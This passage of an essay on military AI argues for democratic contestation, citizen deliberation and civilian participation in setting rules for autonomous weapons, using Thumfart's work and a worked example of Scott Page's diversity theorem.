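The legal scholar Johannes Thumfart (2023) suggests in *The democratic offset* that authoritarian states may have an advantage in military AI because they collect their citizens' data without restriction and have fewer scruples. Democracies have historically been strong in war partly because free citizens will fight hard for a state they regard as their own. This strength may count for less with an army of machines, which needs no motivation and will not disobey if the war is illegitimate.

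Thumfart therefore doubts that "human control" is a good enough standard by itself. Soldiers have a duty to refuse illegal orders, but those in a dictatorship have little chance of doing so, and a rule that treats all soldiers alike obscures this difference. He would restrain human commanders by building weapons that resist illegal orders. He would also strengthen the social conditions in which people learn to disobey, through contestation, deliberation and participation.

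His account of contestation draws on the legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt's "agonistic machine learning", in which an institution that relies on one model of an event must allow other ways of modelling it. If the army's software predicted few civilians in the border zone, critics could run a rival model on the same data and make officials answer for the difference. His account of deliberation uses Hélène Landemore's theory of open democracy, in which ordinary citizens take a direct part in making decisions. Participation includes open-source intelligence, in which civilians analyse public images and data, and the political scientist Gene Sharp's "civilian-based defence", in which a population resists an invader by refusing to cooperate.

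Sharp's idea applies to the conquest order because even if machines took the zone in 72 hours, the 40,000 residents could still refuse to run the waterworks or the schools for the occupier. Ukrainians have reported Russian troops to their government by phone, which is riskier because a civilian who passes on the position of a particular unit may lose legal protection from attack while doing so. Such reporting is also a way of taking part in the fighting, and it gives civilians no say in whether or how their government fights.

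One objection to political debate over military AI is that it takes time, and a democracy that stops to argue will lose to a rival that does not. Thumfart quotes a 2016 article in a Chinese military journal that predicted battle would become too fast for the human brain. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* reports that Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, has described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which a state that restricts its military AI risks giving an advantage to a less careful enemy.

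Much of the objection rests on confusing the speed of fighting with the speed of politics. An interceptor must fire within seconds, but a government can spend months in advance debating what it may fire at without slowing the interceptor. The dilemma is real for limits that make a weapon less effective, such as a ban on attacking people. It hardly applies to rules requiring a minister to approve the area and hours of use beforehand, or the government to inform a committee. Legislatures can also act quickly when they have to. South Korea's voted down martial law in about two and a half hours, with soldiers in the building.

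Thumfart's own reply is that open debate makes better decisions, because people who think differently notice different things. A piece of arithmetic from the social scientist Scott Page shows when this is true. Let *x* be the true value of some quantity, *e* each person's estimate and *m* the average of the estimates. Then

(*m* − *x*)² = average of (*e* − *x*)² − average of (*e* − *m*)²

The squared error of a group's average estimate equals its members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose 10,000 residents will stay in the zone during an attack, and three staff officers estimate 4,000, 5,000 and 6,000. Their average is 5,000 too low. If an aid worker who estimates 15,000 replaces the third officer, the average rises to 8,000, only 2,000 too low. The aid worker's estimate is as far off as the second officer's, but it improves the average because it is too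 high and the officers' estimates are too low.

A fourth officer with the same training would have added little, and so would an outsider who guessed 1,000. The benefit depends on including people whose mistakes differ from the staff's, and a ministry that picks its own critics may not choose such people. Before 2003, Patriot's designers could have used such a critic to ask why its software checked for missiles that Iraq was not known to have.

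The objection still holds in part, for two reasons. Exact thresholds for firing have to stay secret, so a smaller and less varied group must debate them in private. And engineers who update software every week can make a debate that takes months out of date before it ends. Citizens could still debate questions that change more slowly, such as how many civilian deaths a government may risk to stop one armoured vehicle. A panel of citizens chosen by lot could spend a few weekends on that question in peacetime without delaying any operation. The panel would need the power to choose its own witnesses, because otherwise the defence ministry would decide what it heard.
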